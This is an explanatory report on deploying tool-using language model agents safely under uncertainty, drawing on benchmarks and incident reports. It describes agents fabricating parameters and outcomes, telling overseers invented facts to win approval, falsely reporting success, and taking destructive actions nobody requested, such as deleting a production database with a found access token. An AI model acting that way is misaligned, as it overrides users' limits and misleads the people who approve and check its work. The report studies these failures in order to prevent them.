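# Safe deployment of language model agents that take real-world actions under uncertainty

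## What a language model agent does and where uncertainty enters

A language model agent is a language model that can call tools and runs in a loop, so that its outputs cause actions. An agent can issue a refund, for example, whereas a chatbot can only explain the refund policy. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes agents that query databases, edit code, work through websites, hand tasks to other agents and operate laboratory equipment. Deploying such a system safely means, among other things, keeping its honest mistakes from doing serious damage. Some are misinterpretations, in which the agent acts on a reading of the instruction that the user did not intend. Others are fabrications, in which the agent treats as fact something not found in the instruction, the history or the observed environment. Attacks on agents and deliberate misbehaviour by agents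 are different problems that need different defences.

People now give agents long tasks. METR, an evaluation organisation, tracks this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and models released since then manage longer tasks. Zhu and Cai caution that many deployments need a success rate far above 50%, and that the time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can safely run unattended. Many agents do run unattended, though. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve every action automatically in over 40% of sessions. By Anthropic's count, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent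 activity also more than doubled after late 2025.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's assistant to cancel a Friday flight to Denver and book one for Saturday morning instead. The assistant is an agent, and its loop has the same shape as the one that Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the airline case it runs like this:

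1. The harness, meaning the software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the customer's request.
2. The model produces either a message for the customer or a tool call, which is one request to read or change something outside the model. Here the first call asks for the customer's reservations.
3. The harness runs the call and appends the result to the prompt.
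4. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt. Further calls follow: a search for Saturday flights, a cancellation, a booking.
5. When the model produces a message instead of another call, the turn ends, and the customer reads something like "You're now on the 9:10 on Saturday."

Every result stays in the prompt, so if the model misreads a date in the first call, the error can affect all the later calls. The customer sees the closing message only after the calls have run. Bolin notes that one turn can contain hundreds of calls, and that a coding agent's main product is often the code it wrote or edited, with the message as a sign-off.

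The model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into actions. This makes the harness a natural place for permissions, which are rules about which calls may run, with which arguments, and which need a person's approval first. The Codex harness, for instance, adds to the prompt a description of file permissions and network access, a list of folders the agent may write to, and instructions on when to ask before running a command. However, its sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, so a permission that seems to apply to every tool may not cover them.

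Permission is also separate from ability, as Zhu and Cai point out, because a weak model can hold broad credentials while one that reasons well has no authority to act. An agent's autonomy is how far it may act without a person's approval. The travel company might first let the assistant only suggest rebookings, which staff then carry out. Later it might let the assistant rebook once staff approve the details, and later still let it make rebookings below a set price without approval. Each of these periods is a stage, with a fixed set of permitted actions and a fixed level of human review.

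### Lookups, checks and changes

The calls in the Denver example differ greatly in how much harm a mistake would do. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents of this sort on a simulated airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent sees the database only through its 13 tools, six of which write to it.

A lookup, such as retrieving a reservation or searching for flights, does not change the database. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) bases its design on this fact. A cheap model does the lookups alone, and a stronger model steps in only for state-changing actions, because the system can simply discard a wrong lookup. This reasoning does not account for the private information a lookup can expose, or for the possibility that nobody notices a wrong lookup and the agent bases its next change on it.

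Validation checks, which also change nothing, compare a proposed action with the rules and the lookup results. *GRADUS* (2026) sets out the checks that should precede a cancellation at such an airline. The agent needs the customer's ID, the reservation number and a reason, and must list the refund terms and get explicit confirmation. The reservation must exist, and none of its flights may have been taken. At least one of these must also be true: the booking was made within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the cabin is business class, or insurance covers the reason.

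The cancellation tool enforces little of this. It does not check whether part of the trip has been flown, whether a ground for cancelling exists, or whether the customer gave a reason and confirmed. An agent that skips those checks still gets a normal success reply, so the reply is not evidence that the cancellation was allowed. The tools do enforce some other rules. In τ-bench, they return an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile, but they leave the agent to determine how many bags to charge for. Anyone deploying an agent has to find out which checks each tool makes and which depend on the model.

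State-changing actions are calls that alter the world, such as the cancellation, the new booking, a refund or a sent message. Their order can matter as much as their content. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) records a case in which an agent modified an item in an order before making a needed change to the shipping address. The customer wanted both changes, but the first altered the order's status and made the second impossible, so the task failed. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) addresses this problem by making the model pause before a state-changing action and consider whether it could block a later request, for example by cancelling a reservation that the customer will want to change. Cancelling the Friday booking before checking that Saturday has seats is a mistake of this kind, which researchers have measured.

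### What can be undone

In classical planning, an older branch of AI, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the previous state. *POLAR* (2026) traces how later work replaced this yes-or-no test with degrees of reversibility. According to Waghmare and Sufi (2026) in *Can You Undo It?*, exact restoration requires a full record of the prior state. Whoever is acting must also already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

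The cancelled Denver flight probably fails two of these conditions. The airline has a record of the old booking, but the assistant is unlikely to have a tool that reinstates it, and another traveller can take the seat once it goes back on sale. The assistant can book a new seat, perhaps at a higher fare. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action like this compensable, because nothing exactly reverses it but a further action leaves the world in an acceptable state. An action is irreversible when no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. Whether a cancellation is compensable therefore depends on the circumstances. It can be compensable if other suitable seats are available, but irreversible if it gives up the last seat before a wedding.

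Undoing an action also changes state and can do harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored files from saved copies, they recovered the original contents but lost edits that another writer had made after the agent's edit. Deciding which tools are reversible is also hard. They drafted labels for 536 tools, on a scale from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for the least recoverable. Of the 203 tools above R0, 115 were labeled R4. One of them then reviewed a sample with AI assistance, and only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher, meaning less recoverable. This review was not an independent check, and the scale may still be usable, but a deployer should not assume that reversibility is obvious from a tool's name.

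A wrong action is worse than a wrong sentence because a sentence does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a fare is refundable, the customer can still check the ticket or phone the airline before doing anything. When an agent makes a wrong tool call, the effect has already happened by the time anyone reads about it.

A recorded test in *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) shows both kinds of error in one conversation. A customer wanted to cancel a reservation only if it was refundable. The ticket was uninsured economy, booked more than 24 hours earlier, and the customer's reason was a change of plans, so no ground for cancelling applied. The agent treated the booking as within the 24-hour window. The customer approved, expecting a full refund, and the agent cancelled the reservation. In a chat without tools, the false statement about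 the refund would have been the only mistake, and the customer would still have had a ticket. Human approval did not prevent the error because the customer had only the agent's account to rely on.

### Four things an agent may be unsure of

At any point in the loop, the assistant may be unsure what the customer wants, what state the world is in, what an action will do, or whether its own judgement is reliable. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) gives a similar list. Distinguishing these uncertainties is useful because they have different remedies. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, pair an ambiguous request with a question to the user, a missing fact with retrieval or deferral, and an unreliable tool with verification or a repeated query. A single confidence score doesn't show which remedy is needed.

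Uncertainty about what the customer wants begins with the request. "Saturday morning" leaves open the price, the number of stops, and whether to cancel Friday at all if Saturday is full. Such an instruction is underspecified, meaning that even with its context it does not settle which action, target or scope the user means. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, in which an agent must either finalise a reservation or first ask about dates, budget and layovers. The making of τ-bench gives some idea of how much ordinary requests leave open. Yao and colleagues wanted each task to have exactly one correct final database, so they had to repeatedly run the tasks, find the ambiguities and rewrite the instructions, which real customers do not do with their requests. A missing payment preference was enough to produce different outcomes.

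Asking customers does not always establish what they want either. In another case from *CUEing User Simulators*, an agent correctly found that it could not change a basic-economy ticket, then proposed a separate $54 flight as a workaround. The simulated customer said yes and the agent went to book it, although the task called for no new booking. People tend to accept suggestions, so a "yes" to the agent's proposal is weaker evidence of what the customer wanted than it seems.

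The agent is uncertain about the state of the world because it sees so little of it. Oh and colleagues divide the environment into the record of the conversation and past calls, which the agent can read in full, and the database behind the tools, which it can observe only one query at a time. The database can change between queries, so a seat that was free at the third call may be taken by the ninth. Lookups reduce this uncertainty, whereas state-changing actions increase commitment and risk, so it makes sense to do the lookups first. But lookups are not enough, because agents can fetch the correct data and later act on a stale, incomplete or wrongly reconstructed version of it (*LedgerAgent*, 2026).

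An agent may also be uncertain whether its action took effect. For example, a booking call may return "submitted" when the customer needs "confirmed". *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models on twelve kinds of task that require a change, such as a booking or a refund. The first attempt at the change returned an ambiguous status, and the change had taken effect in only half of the runs. The agents completed 67 of the 180 runs in which it had taken effect and 14 of the 180 in which it had not, compared with 70 of 180 when they received ordinary replies. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply came up, the agent neither successfully checked the state nor successfully retried. Most agents probably carried on as if the change had gone through. The test did not include the strongest closed models, which may do better.

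The last uncertainty is about the agent's own judgement. The standard requirement is calibration, which means that a fraction *p* of the answers an agent gives with confidence *p* should be correct. Calibration alone does not make confidence reports useful for deciding which answers to check. An assistant that gets 80% of bookings right and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports do not help identify the bookings that need a second look.

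An agent can be calibrated on each step and still be miscalibrated on the whole task, as Lin and colleagues show. In their example, a task has two steps that each succeed half the time, and the agent correctly reports 50% confidence on each. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of overall success, but the true chance is 50% if both steps depend on the same coin toss, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. The steps in the Denver rebooking also depend on each other, because a misread date would spoil both the cancellation and the booking. In their experiments with four models, on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

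## How a mistaken or fabricated belief becomes a harmful action

An unsure agent can look something up, ask, stop, or guess and carry on. Suppose the lookup in the Denver example returns flights on two consecutive Fridays, and the customer's request doesn't make clear which one to cancel. The table below follows one wrong guess from that point to the closing message. From here on, "belief" means only a statement that the agent's later calls depend on.

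| Link in the chain | What happens | What would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| A gap | The lookup returns Denver flights on Friday the 6th and Friday the 13th. | Asking the customer which one |
| A plausible filler | The model picks the 6th, since people usually mean their next flight. | Labelling the date as a guess |
| The filler becomes a fact | The prompt now contains "customer wants to cancel the 6th", and later calls rely on it. | Requiring that the date come from the customer, or from a lookup with only one match |
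| An action depends on it | The agent cancels the flight on the 6th. | Showing the customer the date and reservation number first |
| The result looks like confirmation | The tool returns a success reply, and the model proceeds as if the right booking is gone. | Looking up the reservations again, which still include a Friday flight to Denver |
| A false report of success | The customer reads "Your Friday flight is cancelled." | Stating the date, so that the customer can spot the error |

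Stopping the chain at the gap costs one question. After the cancellation, a check can only shorten the time before somebody notices.

It is easy to overlook the point where an agent starts treating a guess as fact. The model's earlier guess and the customer's words appear as text in the same prompt, so unless the harness records where each came from, the guess looks as reliable as everything else. The success reply confirms only that a cancellation went through, so it does not correct the guess.

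### Hallucinated actions and wrong actions

Researchers usually use the word "hallucination" for information that a model invents to fill a gap. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the agent's actions and their results, or what the agent currently observes of its environment. For example, acting on a wish that the user never expressed is unfaithful to the instructions, repeating a completed step is unfaithful to the history, and clicking a button that is not on the page is unfaithful to the observations. The definition covers misread context as well as invented context.

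An action can be wrong without being hallucinated, and one of the benchmark's cases includes both kinds of error. In a simulated software company, an agent had to message several colleagues about their invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson but got the click command wrong because it lacked knowledge of the interface. This action was wrong but not hallucinated. The page still showed Mike's chat, but the agent acted as though Mark's had opened and sent Mark's password to Mike. The second action was hallucinated because it conflicted with what the page showed.

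The distinction affects the remedy. Better knowledge of the interface would have fixed the click, but not necessarily the message, because the agent already had the information it needed. Zhang and colleagues argue that further training and added knowledge often fail to make agents faithful to their context, and may make them less faithful by encouraging them to rely on what they learned before.

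The definition has two limits for someone deploying an agent. First, an agent can be faithful to everything it sees and still do harm if the record it reads is wrong. Second, Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones, but an agent can guess and be right by luck. If the customer did mean the flight on the 6th, nobody complains, and a reviewer who counts only bad outcomes will miss the guess, even though the same behaviour can cancel the wrong flight another day.

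In business tasks, fabrications commonly take four forms:

- **Invented parameters** are values that no source supplied. In one MIRAGE-Bench case, an agent asked a colleague for the list of participants in a meeting, and the colleague asked which department had organised it. The agent had no information about this. DeepSeek-chat answered that it was Engineering, and GPT-4o also made up an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash went back to the user to ask.
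- **Claimed actions** are steps that the agent reports but never took, such as emailing a receipt when the log contains no email call.
- **Claimed outcomes** are results that the agent asserts without having observed them. The supposed switch to Mark's chat is one. In other MIRAGE-Bench runs, weaker models overlooked a colleague's reply and declared the task complete.
- **Imagined tool abilities** are functions or limits that a tool does not have, such as a safeguard that would stop a deletion from reaching live data.

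Some fabrications are easier to catch than others. A program can find actions the agent claimed but never took by comparing its message with the log of calls, and it can find many invented parameters by searching for each value in the instructions and the lookup results. Checking a claimed outcome requires a fresh lookup. Imagined tool abilities are harder to catch, because often nothing in the log or the database contradicts them until the call has run. To catch them earlier, somebody has to read the tool's documentation or try the call on a disposable copy of the system.

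Fabrications can also undermine the human approval that is supposed to catch them. In another run in the simulated company, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet messaged the chief technology officer, played by a language model, about taking down some code repositories for a security audit. The officer asked how long the repositories would be offline and whether this would affect ongoing work. The agent replied that the inspection would take one to two weeks and would affect work. Nothing in its context supported either statement. Any approval that followed would have been based on fabricated information, as in the earlier refund case.

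### Testing models at the point of decision

Hallucinated actions are hard to study because two runs from the same starting point can diverge after a few steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore used snapshots of individual decisions. They ran agents in six existing test environments, including websites, office software, code repair and the simulated airline and retail service of τ-bench, and looked for steps where something in the situation tended to provoke a hallucination. They saved the agent's full prompt at each of these steps, keeping only prompts that held enough evidence for a correct decision. A language model, o4-mini, wrote variations on these snapshots to enlarge the set.

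Each tested model then produced one next action per snapshot, and o4-mini labelled it faithful, hallucinated or incomplete. An incomplete action, such as continuing to search for a field that does not exist, neither invents anything nor recognises the problem. o4-mini's verdicts matched human labels in 76% of 160 sampled cases, so small differences between models mean little.

The thirteen models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-chat and DeepSeek-reasoner, Llama 3.1 and 3.3 (70B), and Qwen2.5 in three sizes. The two DeepSeek models could not process some of the longest snapshots. Among the other eleven, the share of hallucinated actions ran from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44% for Llama 3.1, and it varied more with the type of situation than with the model. Commercial models did only slightly better than models whose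 weights anyone can download, and one of the latter, Qwen2.5-32B, hallucinated in fewer snapshots than GPT-4o (32% versus 34%).

| Situation | Hallucinated actions, lowest to highest of the eleven models |
|---|---|
| The user's goal is impossible in this environment | 41.2% to 65.0% |
| A colleague or customer asks something the agent cannot know | 32.3% to 49.6% |
| The previous action did not have the expected effect | 20.5% to 56.4% |
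| The history shows the agent repeating itself | 22.7% to 59.1% |
| The instructions are ambiguous, incomplete or misleading | 20.3% to 49.3% |
| The history contains an error that the environment has flagged | 18.5% to 40.4% |
| A pop-up appears | 0% to 15.0% |

Nine of the eleven models did worst when the goal was impossible. If a button that the task requires is missing, for instance, an agent may try to click it anyway instead of reporting that the task cannot be done. Zhang and colleagues suspect that conversational training causes this, because it rewards plausible completions over admissions of ignorance. That seems likely, but comparing models that are already trained cannot isolate the cause.

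If an agent tries to click a button that does not exist, the action usually just fails. Fabrications are more dangerous when the tool accepts them, as when the agent messages the wrong person or enters a valid reservation number that belongs to the wrong trip.

Zhang and colleagues chose these situations because they tend to cause errors, so the percentages don't measure how often agents in use make errors. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do considerably better, but the incidents below show that newer models still make such mistakes.

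### Finding the step at fault

When a wrong result is discovered, someone has to find where the error began. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested whether language models can do this. They collected 693 trajectories, which are full records of an agent's reasoning, calls and results, from seven agent frameworks. The trajectories averaged 7.6 steps and covered tasks in general knowledge, science, mathematics, general assistance and tool use.

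Liu and colleagues label a trajectory as hallucinated if it ends in a plausible but wrong answer. This standard is looser than MIRAGE-Bench's, since it includes plain arithmetic errors. By this standard, 443 of the 693 trajectories (64%) contained hallucinations. That share can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong, because Liu and colleagues deliberately made the set hard. They dropped runs that had visibly failed, runs with only one or two steps, and runs on which four language models all gave the same diagnosis.

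When an agent gives a wrong final answer, the step at fault is the earliest one whose correction would have made the answer right. In one example, an agent matched three labels, X, Y and Z, to the wrong regions in its first step. It carried the mistake into the parameters of a later Python tool call and then into its answer. Someone looking only at the tool call would see code that ran properly on the wrong inputs.

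Liu and colleagues gave thirteen models the task and the whole trajectory, and asked them to identify the step where the hallucination began. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right for 41.1% of the hallucinated trajectories, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored between 33% and 36%. The eight open-weight models (DeepSeek-V3.1, two versions of Qwen3, three of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3) averaged 10.9%, barely better than chance.

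Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate, which is a concern for agents that take real-world actions. The five commercial models averaged 11.6% on these errors, compared with 7.2% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 19.4%, and GPT-5 scored 4.9%. Ambiguity does not seem to explain the difficulty, since human annotators agreed on the faulty step in 85% of the tool-use tasks before any discussion, more than in any other domain. However, the annotators had the correct answers and reference solutions, and the models did not.

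GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on trajectories of up to five steps to 23.9% on those of eleven or more, and many real agent runs are far longer than that. Showing GPT-5 the trajectory one step at a time, and asking at each step whether something had gone wrong, raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many input tokens. So it probably helps to check steps as they happen instead of handing a finished log to another model. Checks made during the run can also come before an irreversible call.

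### Three losses of real data

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Jer Crane, the founder, described the loss a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database. The deletion took a single call and nine seconds, with no request for confirmation.

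When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. If that is true, the agent imagined an ability its tool did not have. But a model explaining its actions afterwards can produce a plausible story even if it is false, so the explanation is weaker evidence than the command. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent had standing instructions against guessing.

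The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while their customers arrived to collect cars. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms a full recovery and explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies off-site. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay there.

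The two sides disagree about the token, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains. Crane says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes, and offered no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that tokens restricted to a workspace, project or environment did exist, and that this one had access to the entire account. Both accept that the token could do far more than its job required and that Railway's process for creating it did not make this obvious. Both may also be partly right about the restrictions, because the ones Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens limit where a token can be used but not which operations it can perform. A token restricted to staging would presumably have prevented the deletion, but Crane may have had no way to create one that could only manage domains.

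In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent wiped the database on 28 July, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). It had run "migrate diff", a command in the database tool Prisma whose name suggests a harmless comparison. The command can use a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma wipes and rebuilds, and the agent gave it the live database's address for this purpose. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) reports that the reset hit all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because Prisma rebuilt the structure from outdated files that did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups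 and other sources.

Antipov attributes the wipe to the agent mistaking the live database for a temporary one. The command fits about as well with the agent having identified the database correctly but not taken into account that Prisma would wipe it. A clear label on the live database would prevent the first error but not the second. The only public evidence is one developer's Reddit post, which doesn't establish which error occurred.

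The September 2026 loss is also known only from one developer's account. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer was working on software for analysing past prices of stock options, and told Claude Code to make its repairs in a copy of the project and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the copy, known as the mirror. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another one to delete the old mirror first.

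The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk, in this case to the live project. The agent's script treated them as part of the mirror, followed them and deleted what it found. The deletion took 103 seconds, and the script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Only 7,332 of these belonged to the old mirror, and by the developer's count the other 48,218 were live.

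The script could do this because it had access to the live project as well as the mirror. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files a command can reach, but Antipov notes that on Windows the sandbox works only with an added Linux layer. The deletions also damaged the project's local version history, which might have served as a backup, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Antipov mentions no recovery and says nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

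Two other cases follow the same pattern. In one, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent erased the live site and a database holding years of course data. Fortune (2026) traces this to a person's setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation without correct information about what was real and what was safe to delete. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. In the other, Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise a family computer's desktop, and Futurism reports that its script deleted many years of family photos from a folder that it had treated as separate and empty.

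In most of these cases, and perhaps all five, the agent was wrong about what it was acting on. It mistook a live volume for a staging one, a live database for a disposable one, or a link for a folder. It could have caught the mistake by looking up which environment used the volume, which site depended on the database, or where each folder led, but not by checking that the command was correctly written. Each lookup would have taken one or two more calls.

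The agents in July and September both stated plainly that they had destroyed something. In September, the agent also told the developer to stop and read its message, but the script had already finished. An honest report lets recovery start sooner, but it cannot prevent a loss that takes less than two minutes. False reports probably matter more when the damage is harder to notice than an empty database. For example, a customer may not learn that an agent cancelled the wrong flight until they reach the airport.

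### Why incident reports do not give a rate

Incidents like these show that a certain mistake can happen in ordinary use, and often how it happened, but they can't show how common it is. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many times agents had the chance to make the mistake, and nobody who collects incidents from news reports and social media has that number. Without it, readers can't tell whether five deletions occurred in a thousand comparable sessions, which would be alarming, or in a hundred million, which would be reassuring.

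The numerator, the number of reported incidents, is unreliable too. A deleted company database is more likely to be reported than a wrong date in a customer's record. Many people who lose data never publish anything about it, and collections of incidents cannot include errors that nobody notices or guesses that happen to be right. The share of mistakes that become public may also change from month to month with press interest, so a rising count need not mean that agents are getting worse or being used more.

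Several reports of an incident may also amount to only one piece of evidence. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the July case, all apparently based on the same Reddit post. One dates the incident to early August, although Antipov had already written about it on 30 July. In the September case, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on the same Reddit post as the Russian and Ukrainian articles, and that post has since disappeared.

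Entries can also be out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. The entry is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery. Anyone adding up losses from such entries would count data that PocketOS recovered.

Incident counts are also a poor way to compare products. All five cases here involved Anthropic's models, but the reports don't show whether these models make such mistakes more often or developers just give them more of this kind of work.

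## Why open-ended tasks raise the risk and how to narrow them

Experiments can show how much the wording of a request contributes to a loss, because researchers can keep the task the same and change only the instruction. Incident reports seldom show this.

A programmer might ask a coding agent to "clean up the old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and most teams accumulate abandoned ones. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' mistakes includes a case in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a remote repository. The programmer's request is open-ended in four ways, each with its own risk.

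If a programmer asks an agent to delete old branches, the request doesn't specify which branches count as old or where to delete them. "Old" might mean branches whose work is already in the main version, which are usually safe to delete. It might also mean branches that nobody has touched for months, which may hold the only copy of unfinished work. The request could apply to the programmer's own computer, the copy the whole team shares, or both. An agent that guesses can delete the wrong branches even if its command is correct.

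For a team with eighty branches, the job also requires eighty decisions, each of which could be wrong. A bad definition of "old" at the start would affect all of them.

"Clean up" could mean deleting, archiving, renaming or just listing. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a user tells an agent to "handle" a request and the agent pays overdue tickets. "Handle" could mean paying the request, rejecting it or asking what to do. Broad access also widens the range of actions an agent can take. The PocketOS agent's job did not require deleting a storage volume, but the token it found allowed it to.

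The request also doesn't include a test of completion, so the agent may stop too early or go on to tidy things that the programmer never mentioned. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces 619 failed runs on long desktop tasks to their root causes, 23.5% of which were mistakes about when to stop.

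Context can close these gaps, as She and colleagues point out. If the team has a written rule for which branches count as old and what to do with them, and the agent has read it, the same five words may be enough.

### When the target is vague

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduces *UnderSpecBench*, a benchmark that tests what agents do with gaps like these. It covers 69 families of tasks in DevOps (building, releasing and running software), such as deleting stale branches. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

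Ji and colleagues wrote 32 versions of each instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels), and whether the operation falls on a contained system or a shared or live one (two levels). The last factor represents blast radius, or how much a wrong action can affect. The environment, tools and correct action stay the same across all 32 versions, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

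The agents ran in isolated containers, with no person approving their actions. After each run, a program compared the environment's state before and after, and checked the changes against a handwritten list of what the agent should have changed and what it should have left alone. A run was a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. In every other run where the agent acted, it hit a wrong target, exceeded the necessary scope, or both. For example, using a force-delete when an ordinary delete would work counts as exceeding the scope.

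The table pools five pairings of model and harness. Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 each ran in OpenCode. Haiku also ran in Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini also ran in OpenAI's Codex.

| What the wording changed | Runs in which the agent acted | Safe success, among runs that acted | Wrong target, among runs that acted | Excess scope, among runs that acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from unique to vaguest | 70.9% to 59.5% | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
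| Intended action, from clearest to vaguest | 72.3% to 58.5% | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
| Blast radius, from contained to shared | 65.5% to 64.0% | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

Vague targets caused the most harm. The vaguest prompts used phrases like "the old one" where several objects matched, and the agents still acted in most runs, usually on the wrong object. Vague verbs caused less harm, probably because an agent can work out much of the rest from a unique target. But even with a unique target, almost a third of the runs in which the agent acted went beyond the necessary scope.

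Blast radius made almost no difference to whether the agents acted or how well they acted. This manipulation was weaker than the others, since it had only two levels and changed only the prompt. Still, users can't count on agents like these to hold back just because the prompt mentions the live system.

In the study, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted crossed at least one boundary, depending on the pairing. The abstract reports this range without mentioning that it excludes runs in which the agent didn't act. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. Someone estimating the risk of handing over a batch of vague requests needs this lower range, because it measures how often an instruction led to a wrong action.

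Ranking the pairings only by completed tasks would have been misleading. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of safe success over all runs, at 36.8%, but it also hit wrong targets most often (31.8%) and exceeded the scope most often (44.4%). It acted in 83% of runs, far more than any other pairing, so it had more successes and more errors of both kinds.

How often agents exceeded the scope of a task depended on what they could change as well as on what the prompt left out. In the seven groups of tasks that change one bounded object, such as an issue, a build file or a release draft, agents exceeded the scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. Other tasks go through a shared system, such as traffic routing, alerting or capacity limits, where an edit meant for one service can change the behaviour of others. Agents exceeded the scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic, and in 77.2% on infrastructure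 and monitoring. Ji and colleagues say that the last figure comes from few task families and indicates a trend more than a precise rate.

When the agents did not act, they rarely refused outright, with refusals making up at most 2.5% of runs for any pairing of model and harness. Some asked the user a question, while others stopped after a plan or a dry run without saying what they needed. Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. If so, a deployer's rule for when to ask will work better in a harness that offers this action.

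Agents asked questions steadily more often as the target became vaguer, but there was no such steady rise as the intended action became vaguer. For Haiku in Claude Code, the share of runs with a question rose from 30.2% to 63.1% over the first three levels of vagueness about the action, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent has something specific to ask about. An agent that finds four candidate branches can ask which one the user means, whereas a vague purpose or a risky setting doesn't suggest a particular question.

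These percentages probably overstate the problem for the best current agents. Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini are their families' small, cheap models, and larger ones may identify targets better or ask more often. Real workplaces also provide context that a container lacks, and in many of them a person checks the agent's actions before they reach the live system. Each task had a single correct action, so the scoring may have penalised defensible alternatives. The finding that a missing target does more harm than a vague verb is likely to hold longer than the exact rates.

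### When the rules are missing

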